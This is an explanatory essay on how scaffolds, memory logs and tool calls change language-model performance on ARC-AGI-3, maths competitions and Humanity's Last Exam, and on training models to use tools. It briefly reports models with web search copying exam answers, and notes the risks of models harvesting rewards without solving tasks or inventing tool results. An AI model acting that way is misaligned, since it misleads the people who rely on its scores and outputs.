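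Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning, which is harder to explain. Without private reasoning, it may have written more of its thinking in notes, which that harness preserves. But ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so chance may partly explain the difference.

Astra performed better with the Provider Adapter, and it also used 49 percent fewer tokens across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that it solved in both harnesses. At maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of game levels.

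Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, which headlines often compare, come from different harnesses, as TNW points out. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent. A better model thus made up for much of the poor memory management, and better memory management added another 37 points.

Astra also took notes in an unusual way, developing a compact notation for each game. For example, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" meant that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world, an approach he has recommended for nearly a decade. He adds that outsiders don't know how robust this ability is and know little about how the system works.

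The notes support his view that explicit symbols help with such problems. They give weaker support for attaching a symbolic module to a neural network, because here the network wrote the symbols itself as ordinary text. Sutton objected to symbolic elements that people craft by hand, but Astra invented this notation during the games.

### Whether the scaffold did it

The system that scored 62.7 percent and the one that scored 99.9 percent were both assembled systems, and in an important respect the lower-scoring one was further from a single inference process. These results therefore don't show that the model alone was weak and the scaffold supplied the missing intelligence. TNW comes close to that conclusion when it calls the higher-scoring system "an assembled system", though the description is accurate.

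In one continuous run, a model can read everything it has written until the window is full. The Standard harness interrupts the run after each action and removes the reasoning. Retaining the reasoning undoes the interruption, so this part of the improvement shows the value of continuity more than the value of dividing work among separate components. ARC Prize also leaves code execution and web search off by default. (No version of the test is strictly a single inference process, because outside software has to run the game and return each new board.)

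Compaction is different because it does something that a single run can't do on its own. At one token per cell, 500 actions would produce about two million tokens of boards, more than most context windows hold, so at some point the scaffold has to compact the history or the game has to stop. The boards are repetitive, and a game's rules fit on a page once a player understands them, so a summary loses little that matters. This may be why compaction worked so well in these games and so badly on OOLONG-Pairs.

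ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that long tasks need some way of managing memory, but much weaker evidence that reasoning has to be modular. This is not completely clear, because OpenAI doesn't disclose what the retained reasoning contains.

In response to OpenAI's July results on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said he rejects scaffolds that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He concedes that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies.

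An earlier test shows why he makes this distinction. The Decoder reported when the benchmark came out that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted scaffold, scored 97.1 percent on a game the scaffold's designers knew and zero on an unfamiliar one. The designers had presumably built their understanding of the first game into the scaffold. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no such understanding, and they helped across the whole set of games.

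### A complete log and code to search it

Fox and colleagues tried a different remedy, a scaffold called PRO-LONG that writes every action, plan and board to a log file. The model searches the file with code. The comparison agent had the same coding tools and could write its own notes, but had no automatic log. On the public games, with at most 500 actions per game, the log raised GPT-5.5's average score from 24.0 to 41.2 percent. The average gain across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 was 18 percentage points.

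With the log available, a smaller context window did not lower the score. GPT-5.5 scored 44.3 percent with a limit of 64,000 tokens and 41.2 percent with 244,000, a difference small enough to be chance. The model's own notes also made little difference. When the researchers erased its other files after each call, its score fell by half a point, compared with four points for the agent without a log.

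The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't reveal the rules. In one of these games, the player steers two blocks through a maze at the same time. GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent in all five runs with the log but averaged 34.2 percent without it. The log made little difference in games where one look at the board gives most of the information.

But a complete record is of little use without a good way to search it. When GPT-5.5 could only open and read the log, it scored 23.1 percent, about the same as the agent with a full set of tools but no log. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2 percent, adding Python raised it to 38.3, and adding tools for writing and editing files raised it to 41.2. The gain from Python can't all be due to memory, since the model also used Python to simulate the games and search for routes.

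The researchers also tested memory across games of NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. An agent played five games in a row in the same dungeon. By the fifth game, GPT-5.6's best score so far averaged 24.5 percent when it had a log of all earlier games and 13.5 percent when it didn't. Kimi K3's averaged 11.3 and 5.1 percent.

The highest publicly claimed scores on ARC-AGI-3 involve similar code tools. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that score for Claude Opus 5 and compares it with the model's official 30.16 percent. The company ran the test itself and mentions 25 games, the size of the public set, while the official score comes from the semi-private set. Its agent also used PRO-LONG's logging method and could run shell commands and Python, which Opus 5 could not do in the official test. The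 gap of almost 70 points therefore reflects different games, a complete log and the ability to run programs.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a score of 98.98 percent for their system, Schema. It has Claude models write each game's rules as a program and test them against past observations. This score is also self-reported. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a stronger model and kept the better result.

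ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG but did not publish a score. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. These programs used observations from the log, but they also did part of the reasoning. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

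## What tool calls add

The programs that Astra wrote for the maze game helped it in two ways. Its path-finding program worked out paths that followed from the log, which Astra could have done in writing, but more slowly. Its program for checking predictions needed data on what the guards had done, which could only come from the game.

Other tools also supply computation or information. A calculator or a code interpreter usually supplies computation. Its result follows from what is already in the context window, so a model with enough room could in principle write out the same steps. A search engine, a thermometer or a firm's client list supplies information from outside the window, which the model can't derive by reasoning, like the missing 57th swap in the cup game.

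Running a software test can do computation for a model, give it new information, or both. If the model had the whole program and every detail of the machine in its context window, it could trace the program step by step and predict whether the test passes. In practice, the result usually gives the model new information, because it may depend on a library version or database contents that the model has never seen.

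### One call from start to finish

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, print several transcripts of a model using Python. In one of them, a polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of length b, where a and b differ, and all its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. The question is for how many pairs (m, n), with neither number above 100, such a polygon exists. The call works like this:

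1. The model reasons in text. Each side takes up an angle at the centre of the circle, and the angles must add up to a full turn. The model concludes that the polygon exists if m·arcsin(x/2) + n·arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π for some x between 0 and 1 other than ½, where x stands for a/(a + b).
2. It sees no way to solve this equation directly, so it writes a short program that tests all 10,000 pairs, and puts the program between two markers that mean "run this".
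3. The scaffold detects the closing marker, pauses the model and sends the program to a Python interpreter.
4. The interpreter runs the program, which prints 940.
5. The scaffold adds "940" to the context between another pair of markers, and the model resumes. For the next forward pass, the result is simply more text.
6. The model gives 940 as its answer.

The answer is correct, but the model could have found it without the call. At the two ends of the range, the left side of the equation minus π equals (n − 6)π/6 and (m − 6)π/6. It follows, with a little more algebra, that a solution exists exactly when one of m and n is below 6 and the other is above 6, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs. That argument takes a few lines, whereas carrying out the program's method in text would take several hundred tokens for each of 10,000 pairs, or millions in all.

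*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) defines tool calls formally and allows the tool to have its own memory, so the same command can give different results at different times. The paper also distinguishes models that may make only one call from models that may call a tool, read the result and call again. State space models, which are an alternative to transformers and have a fixed-size internal memory, can learn to solve problems longer than any in their training data if they can call an external memory repeatedly, but a single call isn't enough.

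### The random-oracle proof

Wu and colleagues had argued that reinforcement learning can't teach a model solutions it never samples. Lin and Xu set out to prove that tools remove this restriction.

Their proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary box from cryptography. For every new input, the box picks m bits at random, and it returns the same bits if it receives that input again. Suppose that a correct solution y\* has to include the oracle's output for some input. A model that can call the oracle gets all m bits right. The same model without the oracle has to guess them, and the guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If p(y\*) is the probability of producing the solution with the tool and q(y\*) the probability without it, then

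q(y\*) = p(y\*) · 2⁻ᵐ.

With m = 256, the factor is about 10⁻⁷⁷, so no realistic number of attempts would succeed.

Lin and Xu describe the oracle as an idealisation of real hash functions such as SHA-256, which computers use to make short fingerprints of files. But SHA-256 is a published procedure that anyone can carry out with pen and paper. By a rough count, hashing a short message takes about 2,000 simple operations on 32-bit numbers. At 50 tokens each, the whole calculation takes 100,000 tokens and fits in a large context window. A careful model can therefore compute the hash instead of guessing it, and the factor of 2⁻ᵐ no longer applies. For a real hash function, the tool only saves tokens and prevents mistakes.

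The output of a true random oracle can't be derived from the model's weights or context, so a tool that provides it removes a ceiling in principle. But the tool does this by supplying information, and a user could close the gap just as well by pasting the output into the prompt. The proof doesn't show that a model reasons better with a tool. It fits search engines much better than Python, and Lin and Xu extend it to search engines in an appendix. The harder a web page is to predict from the question, the less likely a model is to write the page's contents by luck.

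### A loop over ten million numbers

The paper's argument about cost is more convincing for code interpreters. A program that checks every number up to ten million is a loop of a few dozen tokens, and it hardly gets longer if the limit rises to ten billion. A model working in text has to write out every check. At ten tokens per check, ten million checks take 100 million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a price of $50 per million output tokens, so the checks would cost $5,000 even if a context window could hold them.

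Lin and Xu formalise this as feasible support. A strategy is in a model's feasible support for a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of carrying it out within that budget. The budget covers the prompt, the model's own text and everything sent to or from the tool. They prove that a text-only model's feasible support is always a strict subset of the feasible support of a model with a tool.

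The theorem's conditions are printed in the wrong order. Lin and Xu state that for any non-trivial class of problems, there is a problem size at which text falls short, however large the token budget. But once the size is fixed, a large enough budget will always cover it, and a billion tokens would be plenty for the ten million checks. In the proof, they choose the budget first and then find a problem too large for it. That version holds for many tasks, and it describes a ceiling for a fixed budget.

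Where the data is stored also matters. Another of the paper's examples is a system of 1,000 linear equations, which a single call to a numerical library can solve. The system has a million coefficients, and if they're in the prompt, they take up most of the budget before the model has written anything. The call uses little of the budget only if the program can read the coefficients from a file.

Finally, the theorem is about strategies, and Lin and Xu count two solutions as the same strategy only if they use the same core algorithm. A text-only model can't test 10,000 kinds of polygon within a small budget, but the theorem doesn't rule out its using the short argument that makes the testing unnecessary.

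### Competition mathematics with and without Python

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on 10,000 maths problems while it could run Python. They then compared it with the original model working only in text. They tested both models on two years of the AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year, and on Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 very hard problems whose answers a program can check. They limited each response to 16,384 tokens. The scores are pass@k, the percentage of problems solved at least once in k attempts, for k = 1 and k = 256.

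| Benchmark | Text, 1 attempt | Python, 1 attempt | Text, 256 attempts | Python, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

When Yue and colleagues trained models in text alone, the original models caught up after enough attempts, but here the original model did not catch up with the model that had Python. On the AIME, the model with Python led at 256 attempts by only two problems in one year and three in the other, so Omni-MATH-512 is the better evidence. The model with Python solved 420 of its problems at least once, and the original model solved 350. The model with Python solved 79 problems that the original never did, but it never solved nine that the original did. Those nine may be surprising, since a model can always choose not to use the tool, which Lin and Xu's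 first proof relies on.

Only the model with Python had gone through the extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Python. Lin and Xu trained a text-only model in the same way but left it out of the pass@k results. The extra training probably doesn't explain the lead at 256 attempts, since in Yue's experiments such training tended to lower scores at that many attempts, but it may explain much of the lead at one attempt. The token limit also disadvantages a model that has to write out its calculations, so with a higher limit the original model might have solved some of the 79.

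Lin and Xu also asked whether Python helped only with problems that amount to calculation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each problem's "algorithmic friendliness" from 1, for abstract problems that computation can't solve, to 5, for direct applications of a textbook algorithm. Python helped most with problems rated 4 or higher, but on problems rated 2.5 or lower, the model with Python was still ahead by about 9 percentage points at 256 attempts. Lin and Xu conclude that the model uses the interpreter to explore examples and test conjectures as well as to calculate.

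The model could have made this gain without understanding the problems better, because a numerical experiment can reveal an answer without explaining it, and only the answers were scored. Lin and Xu give an example in which the model has to find the largest λ for which one of two related cubic equations always has a root a + bi with |b| at least λ|a|. The model guesses √3 from a simple case, tries other cases in Python, finds nothing that contradicts the guess and then writes a proof. The answer is right, but the proof wrongly treats a multiple of a as positive, although a is −½ in the model's own simple case. Lin and Xu describe it as a rigorous algebraic proof.

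### Facts in the weights and facts in a database

Mathematics problems mostly call for computation. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, studied information instead, comparing models that store facts in their weights with models that look them up. (A version at the ICLR conference in 2026 has the title *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.)

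They first prove a limit on storage by counting. A network with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2ᵇᴾ possible settings, and every possible set of facts needs a setting of its own. A fact with 100 equally possible values takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Therefore

P ≥ (number of facts × average bits per fact) / b.

In a later experiment, small transformers learned facts about invented people, each with a birthplace, birth date, address and occupation. Each fact contained about 7.8 bits on average. Models without a database needed roughly eight more parameters for every extra fact, and about 87,000 to recall 95 percent of 10,000 facts.

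Models that could query a database also needed more parameters as the number of facts grew, but only up to about 1,000 facts. Below that point, they mostly memorised the facts, and on a database of new people they did worse than a model that gives everyone the same answer. Above it, they learned to copy the name from the question into a query and the result into the answer, which takes the same few parameters however many people are in the database. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer with eight layers is enough to do this.

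The storage limit is a hard ceiling only for a model of a given size, and larger models can store more. Earlier experiments put capacity at about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold some 250 billion facts of about 8 bits each. So when a leading model doesn't know somebody's birth date, lack of space is probably not the reason. The date is more likely to be private, too rare in the training data or too recent. Making the model larger doesn't help with a fact that nobody had recorded when training ended.

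Training an existing model to memorise new facts can also weaken its other abilities. In experiments with models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters and up to 50,000 of the invented facts, models that memorised the facts got worse at HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible end to a passage. The smallest models got worse by the most. Models that learned to query the database kept nearly all of their ability, and they learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps.

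The storage argument is strongest for facts that no rule connects. When the researchers gave members of the same family the same birthplace, address and occupation, models needed fewer parameters to learn the data. *T1* (2025) applies a similar argument to checking sums, where it is much weaker. According to the paper, a model without a tool has to memorise an amount of information that grows with M³ to judge whether a + b = c for numbers below M. For M = 1,000, there are about two billion combinations of a, b and c. But addition follows a short rule, so a model doesn't need to store them all, as the nearly perfect sums in Kreitner and colleagues' tests suggest.

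### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Few developers test a model on the same benchmark with and without tools, and many of the published pairs of scores are for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Most of the figures below are the developers' own, but all come from second-hand sources. The web page *Humanity's Last Exam* summarises Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview, and a comment on the forum post *System Card* quotes Anthropic's scores for Claude Mythos 5. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* cites DeepSeek's report on V4-Pro. The remaining pairs come from Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE*, except the pair for Claude Opus 4.5, which comes from Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE Full*.

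| Developer | Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 30.8% | 43.2% | 12.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 (2025) | 25.1% | 40.8% | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.7 (2025) | 24.8% | 42.8% | 18.0 |
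| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 30.5% | 50.4% | 19.9 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 31.5% | 51.8% | 20.3 |

The gap between scores with and without tools has narrowed for Anthropic's models but grown slightly for DeepSeek's and Z.ai's, so there is no general trend yet. Anthropic's gap has narrowed partly because better models miss fewer questions without tools, which leaves fewer to gain. Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview each gained a net 18 percent of the questions they missed without tools, and only Mythos 5 gained less, at 13 percent.

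The scores of Anthropic's models with tools have also nearly stopped rising. OpenAI lists 63.6 percent for Claude Opus 5, 63.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 65.0 for Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 57.2 for its own GPT-6 Astra. It gives no scores without tools. Perhaps search and code don't help with most of the remaining questions, or some of the questions are faulty. In either case, the gap between scores with and without tools would shrink as models learned to answer the other questions unaided.

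These pairs don't isolate the effect of tools. With tools, Mythos Preview could search the web, read pages and run code, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of extra information from that of extra computation. It could also compact its context every 50,000 tokens and continue for up to three million tokens, which let it work for much longer. Wizwand's two lists differ by more than two points on Opus 4.5's score without tools, which is a large discrepancy when the gap being measured is 12 points.

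A model that can search the web may also find the exam's answers. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for copied answers, which it marked as wrong. Such checks can miss cheating. Anthropic (2026) lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 with tools from 53.1 to 53.0 percent after a better detector found three more cases.

The benefit also varies with the task. Moonshot's page for *Kimi K3* gives scores with and without tools on tests that involve images. Tools raised the model's score from 23 to 41 percent on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, with a puzzle counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On MMMU-Pro, which asks university-level questions, tools raised the score only from 81.6 to 83.4 percent. The ZeroBench pictures presumably contain the information the model needs, so the gain there probably comes from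 computation, such as enlarging a detail and measuring it.

### Wrong calls, misleading results and delay

A tool can only respond to the request it receives, and the MRKL system's remaining mistakes came from faulty requests. Longer sequences of calls give a model more chances to make such errors. Hao, Jin and colleagues report in *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling* that models often fail at tasks with several steps because they know too little about the tools or don't apply what they know. In experiments in *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025), rewarding models only for finishing tasks made them overuse tools, while rewarding them only for precise calls left tasks unfinished.

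Even a valid call can return a misleading result. Lin and Xu's proofs assume that the tool computes what the solution requires, but Python will run a program that answers the wrong question and print a number just as precise as the correct one. The polygon program looked for a solution by checking whether the two sides of the equation swapped order between the ends of an interval. If they had swapped twice within one interval, the program would have missed both solutions. The model's reasoning did not cover this case, and its answer was right only because no such case exists. A search engine can also return an outdated or incorrect page, and once the text is in the context window, later reasoning may build on it.

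The model also has to use the result correctly. In an illustration by Houliston and colleagues, the database gives a person's birth year as 1998 and the model answers 1988. This is presumably a misprint, but a model that made the same mistake would give a wrong answer even though the look-up was correct.

Finally, tool calls take time. A model that looks up a fact instead of recalling it has to write a query, wait and read the reply, which also takes up space in the context window. The delays add up when a model operates a computer, because it has to look at the screen repeatedly between actions. In OpenAI's simulations on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and needed about 75 minutes per task. Astra scored 72.6 percent and still needed about 40 minutes.

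## How models learn to use tools

People who claim that a generative model can't finish complex projects alone usually make an exception for models that learn to use tools. Access to a tool is not enough. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offered a Python interpreter to two open reasoning models from the Qwen3 family. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard maths problems, the smaller model ran a program about once in 14 attempts and the larger one almost never. Even so, accuracy fell from 54.3 to 50.3 percent for the smaller model and from 66.0 to 58.0 percent for the larger one.

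### Prompts and self-labelled text

In 2022, Yao and colleagues proposed ReAct, an early method that prompts a model to alternate between reasoning and requests to a tool such as a search engine, without changing the model's weights. The prompt contains a few worked examples, and the model continues in the same style. But somebody has to write the examples and know in advance which tools the task needs.

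In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to teach GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, when to use tools by training it on ordinary text. They had the model insert possible tool calls into a large collection of web pages. Software ran each call, and a filter kept only those whose results made the following text easier to predict. The researchers then trained GPT-J on the same pages with the remaining calls included.

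The filter compares two losses. A loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next tokens, averaged over five tokens with the most weight on the first. L⁺ is the loss when the model sees the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss with no call at all or with the call but no result, whichever is smaller. The call survives if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool. Including the call without its result prevents a call from getting credit merely because its wording hints at the answer.

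One page gave the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres. When a question-answering tool returned that number, the loss fell by 2.08, so the next tokens became about eight times as probable on average. In another case, the model saw "85 patients (23%)" and divided 85 by 23, which made the text no easier to predict. The filter also makes mistakes. On a page about a "fast train to success", a search returned an article about a song called "Fast Train", and the loss still fell by 0.92.

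Toolformer scored 40.4 percent on ASDiv, a set of school maths problems, when it could use its calculator and 14.8 percent when it couldn't. GPT-3, which is about 25 times as large, scored 14.0 percent. GPT-3 did much better than Toolformer on trivia questions, partly because Toolformer could search only once per question and couldn't rephrase a failed query. Toolformer also couldn't use one tool's output as another's input, because the researchers had generated each call in its training data separately.

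Toolformer also rarely used its tools with ordinary decoding, calling one on only 8.5 percent of one set of questions. The researchers instead had the software start a call whenever the marker for a call was among the ten most likely next tokens. The decision about when to call a tool therefore still depended partly on the software around the model.

### Reinforcement learning with tools

Many later systems learned by imitating good solutions that contained tool calls. According to *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), models trained this way keep to the patterns in their examples and often fail to adapt to how hard a problem is. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model try different ways of using a tool and reinforces those that lead to correct answers.

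Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, trained a model to use Python on maths problems. They began with a short stage of imitation, for which they took written solutions and replaced the hand calculations with programs and their outputs. Then they repeated the following steps:

1. The model works on a problem and can run programs along the way, as in the polygon example. If a program crashes, the model gets the error message.
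2. The verifier scores the final answer 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is not.
3. Training makes the tokens that the model wrote in successful attempts more probable and those in unsuccessful attempts less probable. It skips the text that came from the interpreter.

The score doesn't depend on whether the model used Python or whether its programs ran.

The omission in the last step is called loss masking. In simplified form, one attempt changes the weights in the direction

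Σ I(t) · A · ∇ log π(yₜ | everything before yₜ).

The sum runs over all tokens in the attempt. A is the advantage, or how much better the attempt scored than expected, and ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that makes token yₜ more probable. I(t) is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if a tool returned it. Returned text still influences what the model writes next, but the model doesn't learn to produce it.

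Without the mask, a successful search would also train the model to write the web page the search engine found. At best this adds noise, and it might encourage the model to invent results. *R-Search* (2025) masks retrieved documents but not the evidence the model writes down after reading them, because the model needs to learn what to keep.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, tested the mask on a 7-billion-parameter model that could search Wikipedia. Across seven question sets, the model gave the exact answer 43.1 percent of the time when trained with the mask and 34.3 percent when trained without it. The mask helped on every set, but the comparison appears to rest on one training run with it and one without. Replacing PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used here, with GRPO lowered the same model's score by about as much as removing the mask did.

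Training with search also did better than two simpler methods. The same model reached 27.6 percent after reinforcement learning without search, and 30.4 percent when software ran a single search using the question as the query and pasted in the results. A model with 3 billion parameters gained less, reaching 33.6 percent at best, compared with 27.0 percent for a single automatic search.

For mathematics, Feng and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 26.7 percent on the 2024 AIME. The imitation stage raised this to 40.9 percent, and 400 steps of reinforcement learning with Python raised it to 67.0 percent. Reinforcement learning in text alone reached 40.0 percent after 1,080 steps. The model's answers also shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 because programs replaced long calculations. By the end, nearly 98 percent of answers contained code.

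The imitation stage isn't always necessary. *ToRL* (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, and its 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3 percent on the same competition, about 14 points higher than with reinforcement learning that used text alone.

Scoring only the final answer works for mathematics, where a program can check it. A request such as booking a restaurant may need several tools with the right settings. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) argues that matching a final answer gives too little feedback for these requests, so it rewards the tool calls themselves. Feng and colleagues avoided such extra rewards because a model may learn to collect them without solving the problem.

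### Why a bonus for early calls backfires

Models trained on final answers often reason in text first and run a program only at the end. Cheng and colleagues show how this can fail. On a counting problem, an untrained model calculated that there were 75.625 possibilities, even though the answer had to be a whole number. It then wrote a program containing the same wrong assumptions. The program rounded the result down, and the model answered 75 instead of the correct 88.

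Lin and Xu tried to encourage earlier calls by adding a small bonus to the score of correct answers whose first program came early. Training soon collapsed because GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

Suppose the reward includes a bonus for calling Python early, and all the attempts in a group are correct. Subtracting the group's average reward removes the point that each attempt got for being correct, which leaves only the differences in the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges these differences to the size that differences in correctness normally have. Attempts that called Python later than average get a negative advantage, so training makes these correct solutions less likely. A smaller bonus doesn't help, because it shrinks the differences and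 the standard deviation by the same factor.

Their alternative, Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization (ASPO), leaves the score alone. It first calculates the advantage from correctness and then adjusts it for correct answers that contain code:

A = A_correct + clip(δ · (p − p̄) / L̄, −k · A_correct, k · A_correct).

Here p is the position of the first program, and p̄ and L̄ are the average position and average length for the correct answers with code in the group. The number δ is negative, so an early first program raises the advantage. The clip function limits the adjustment to a fraction k < 1 of the original advantage, so a correct answer never ends up with a negative advantage.

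The table applies both methods to four correct attempts, using one of Lin and Xu's settings for ASPO (δ = −2 and k = 0.7) and assuming an average length of 8,000 tokens.

| Position of first program | Bonus, all attempts correct | ASPO, all attempts correct | ASPO, four other attempts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +1.34 | 0 | +1.38 |
| 2,000 | +0.45 | 0 | +1.13 |
| 3,000 | −0.45 | 0 | +0.88 |
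| 4,000 | −1.34 | 0 | +0.63 |

With ASPO, a group of entirely correct attempts teaches the model nothing about timing, because the adjustment can't exceed a fraction of zero.

Training with ASPO remained stable. The average position of the first program moved from about token 4,000 to token 1,000, and the number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME did not change measurably. Lin and Xu had hoped that earlier calls would lead to new ways of solving problems, but this result shows only that developers can change when and how often a model calls tools without measurably reducing its accuracy.

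### Adding tools to a strong reasoning model

Cheng and colleagues developed a training recipe for models like the two Qwen3 models that had done worse when offered Python. They first had a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, write solutions for the smaller models to imitate. A small model learned more from GPT-OSS-120B's short programs, which reused earlier results, than from the long, self-contained programs written by MiniMax-M2.7, another candidate that was about as accurate.

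The researchers then selected problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved much more often with Python than without it. They also discarded solutions longer than 16,000 tokens, which raised the trained model's score on one maths competition from 78.3 to 82.5 percent.

Training only on solutions that used tools made the 4-billion-parameter model much worse at solving problems without them. Its accuracy on BeyondAIME without tools fell from 54.3 to 34.1 percent, and 44 percent of its answers ran out of tokens. Mixing in solutions that didn't use tools raised its accuracy to 49.0 percent.

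When the imitation stage stopped also mattered. The larger, 30-billion-parameter model first learned to make tool calls without benefiting from them, then began to benefit from them, and finally started copying incidental features of its teacher, such as the length of its answers. Reinforcement learning eventually collapsed when it started from the first or last phase, even though the model's accuracy was highest in the last.

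The final stage used reinforcement learning on 4,325 hard problems, each in one version with Python and one without. Only correct answers earned a reward. Training was stable only if the model learned from attempts its current version had just written. Reusing one batch of attempts for four successive updates caused another collapse.

The recipe produced two models called TRICE. The scores are percentages.

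| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, no tools | 82.5 | 68.8 | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| TRICE 4B, no tools | 79.2 | 71.3 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| TRICE 4B, Python | 96.7 | 86.7 | 71.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3 30B, no tools | 88.8 | 75.6 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
| TRICE 30B, no tools | 89.2 | 81.7 | 71.0 | 72.3 |
| TRICE 30B, Python | 99.2 | 92.5 | 82.5 | 80.3 |

Performance without tools stayed about the same or improved, except for the smaller model's score on AIME 2025. Some of the overall gain therefore comes from the additional training and would remain without Python. On BeyondAIME, the larger model gained about 5 points from the training and another 11.5 from having Python. The paper doesn't include a model trained for equally long without tools, so it can't show whether practising with Python helped the model reason in text.

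With Python, the 30-billion-parameter model also did better than much larger models working in text. It scored 82.5 percent on BeyondAIME, compared with 71.8 percent for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and 76.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. BeyondAIME problems have short, checkable answers, and many are easier to solve by testing cases on a computer, so the advantage may be smaller on other kinds of problems.

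### Putting tool manuals into the weights

A model also has to know which tools exist and how to call them. The scaffold usually puts this documentation in the prompt, but that becomes impractical with thousands of tools. In *TInR*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to store the documentation in its weights.

In one approach, researchers gave each tool its own new token. They trained the model to produce the token after reading the tool's documentation, to reproduce the documentation after seeing the token, and to choose tools for a user's request. They then trained it further with imitation and reinforcement learning. This training stored only knowledge about the tools in the weights. A model that has memorised how to call a weather service must still call it to get today's weather, and the service runs outside the model.

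Training a model to use tools does not fully replace the tools' documentation. Xu and colleagues write that their trained model needs no external documentation, but in their prompt the model first names the tools it wants, then receives their documentation before filling in the details of each call. With this two-step prompt, 61.3 percent of the model's answers matched the reference calls exactly, compared with 43.4 percent when it had to write the calls in one step from memory.

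The method seems to help most with choosing tools. The model picked exactly the right tools for 78.3 percent of requests, compared with 60.8 percent for a system from Qian and colleagues that searched the documentation and passed the results to the model. For complete calls, the lead shrank to about 7 points. The tests compared the calls with reference answers, so they don't show how often users would have got what they asked for.

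Memorising documentation saves time when there are many tools. A model that had memorised it handled about nine requests a minute regardless of the number of tools, while the rate for a model that read documentation in its prompt fell from about five to two as the number of tools rose from 200 to 500. With fewer than about 100 tools, reading was faster. However, a model that relies on memory needs more training when tools are added. On one set of new tools, further training raised exact matches from 15.5 to 60.5 percent but lowered accuracy on the earlier tools by about two points.

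### What stays outside the model

The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes tool use within reasoning as a baseline feature of advanced agentic models. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach them both how and when to use tools.

This training moves much of the control over tools into the model's weights, while the tools themselves stay outside the model. In the 2022 MRKL system, a separate router sent each request to a calculator or a database. A model trained like ReTool's makes that choice itself, and also determines what to do after an error and when to stop. This is roughly what Brown predicted for routers, and it fits Sutton's preference for learned methods over hand-built ones.

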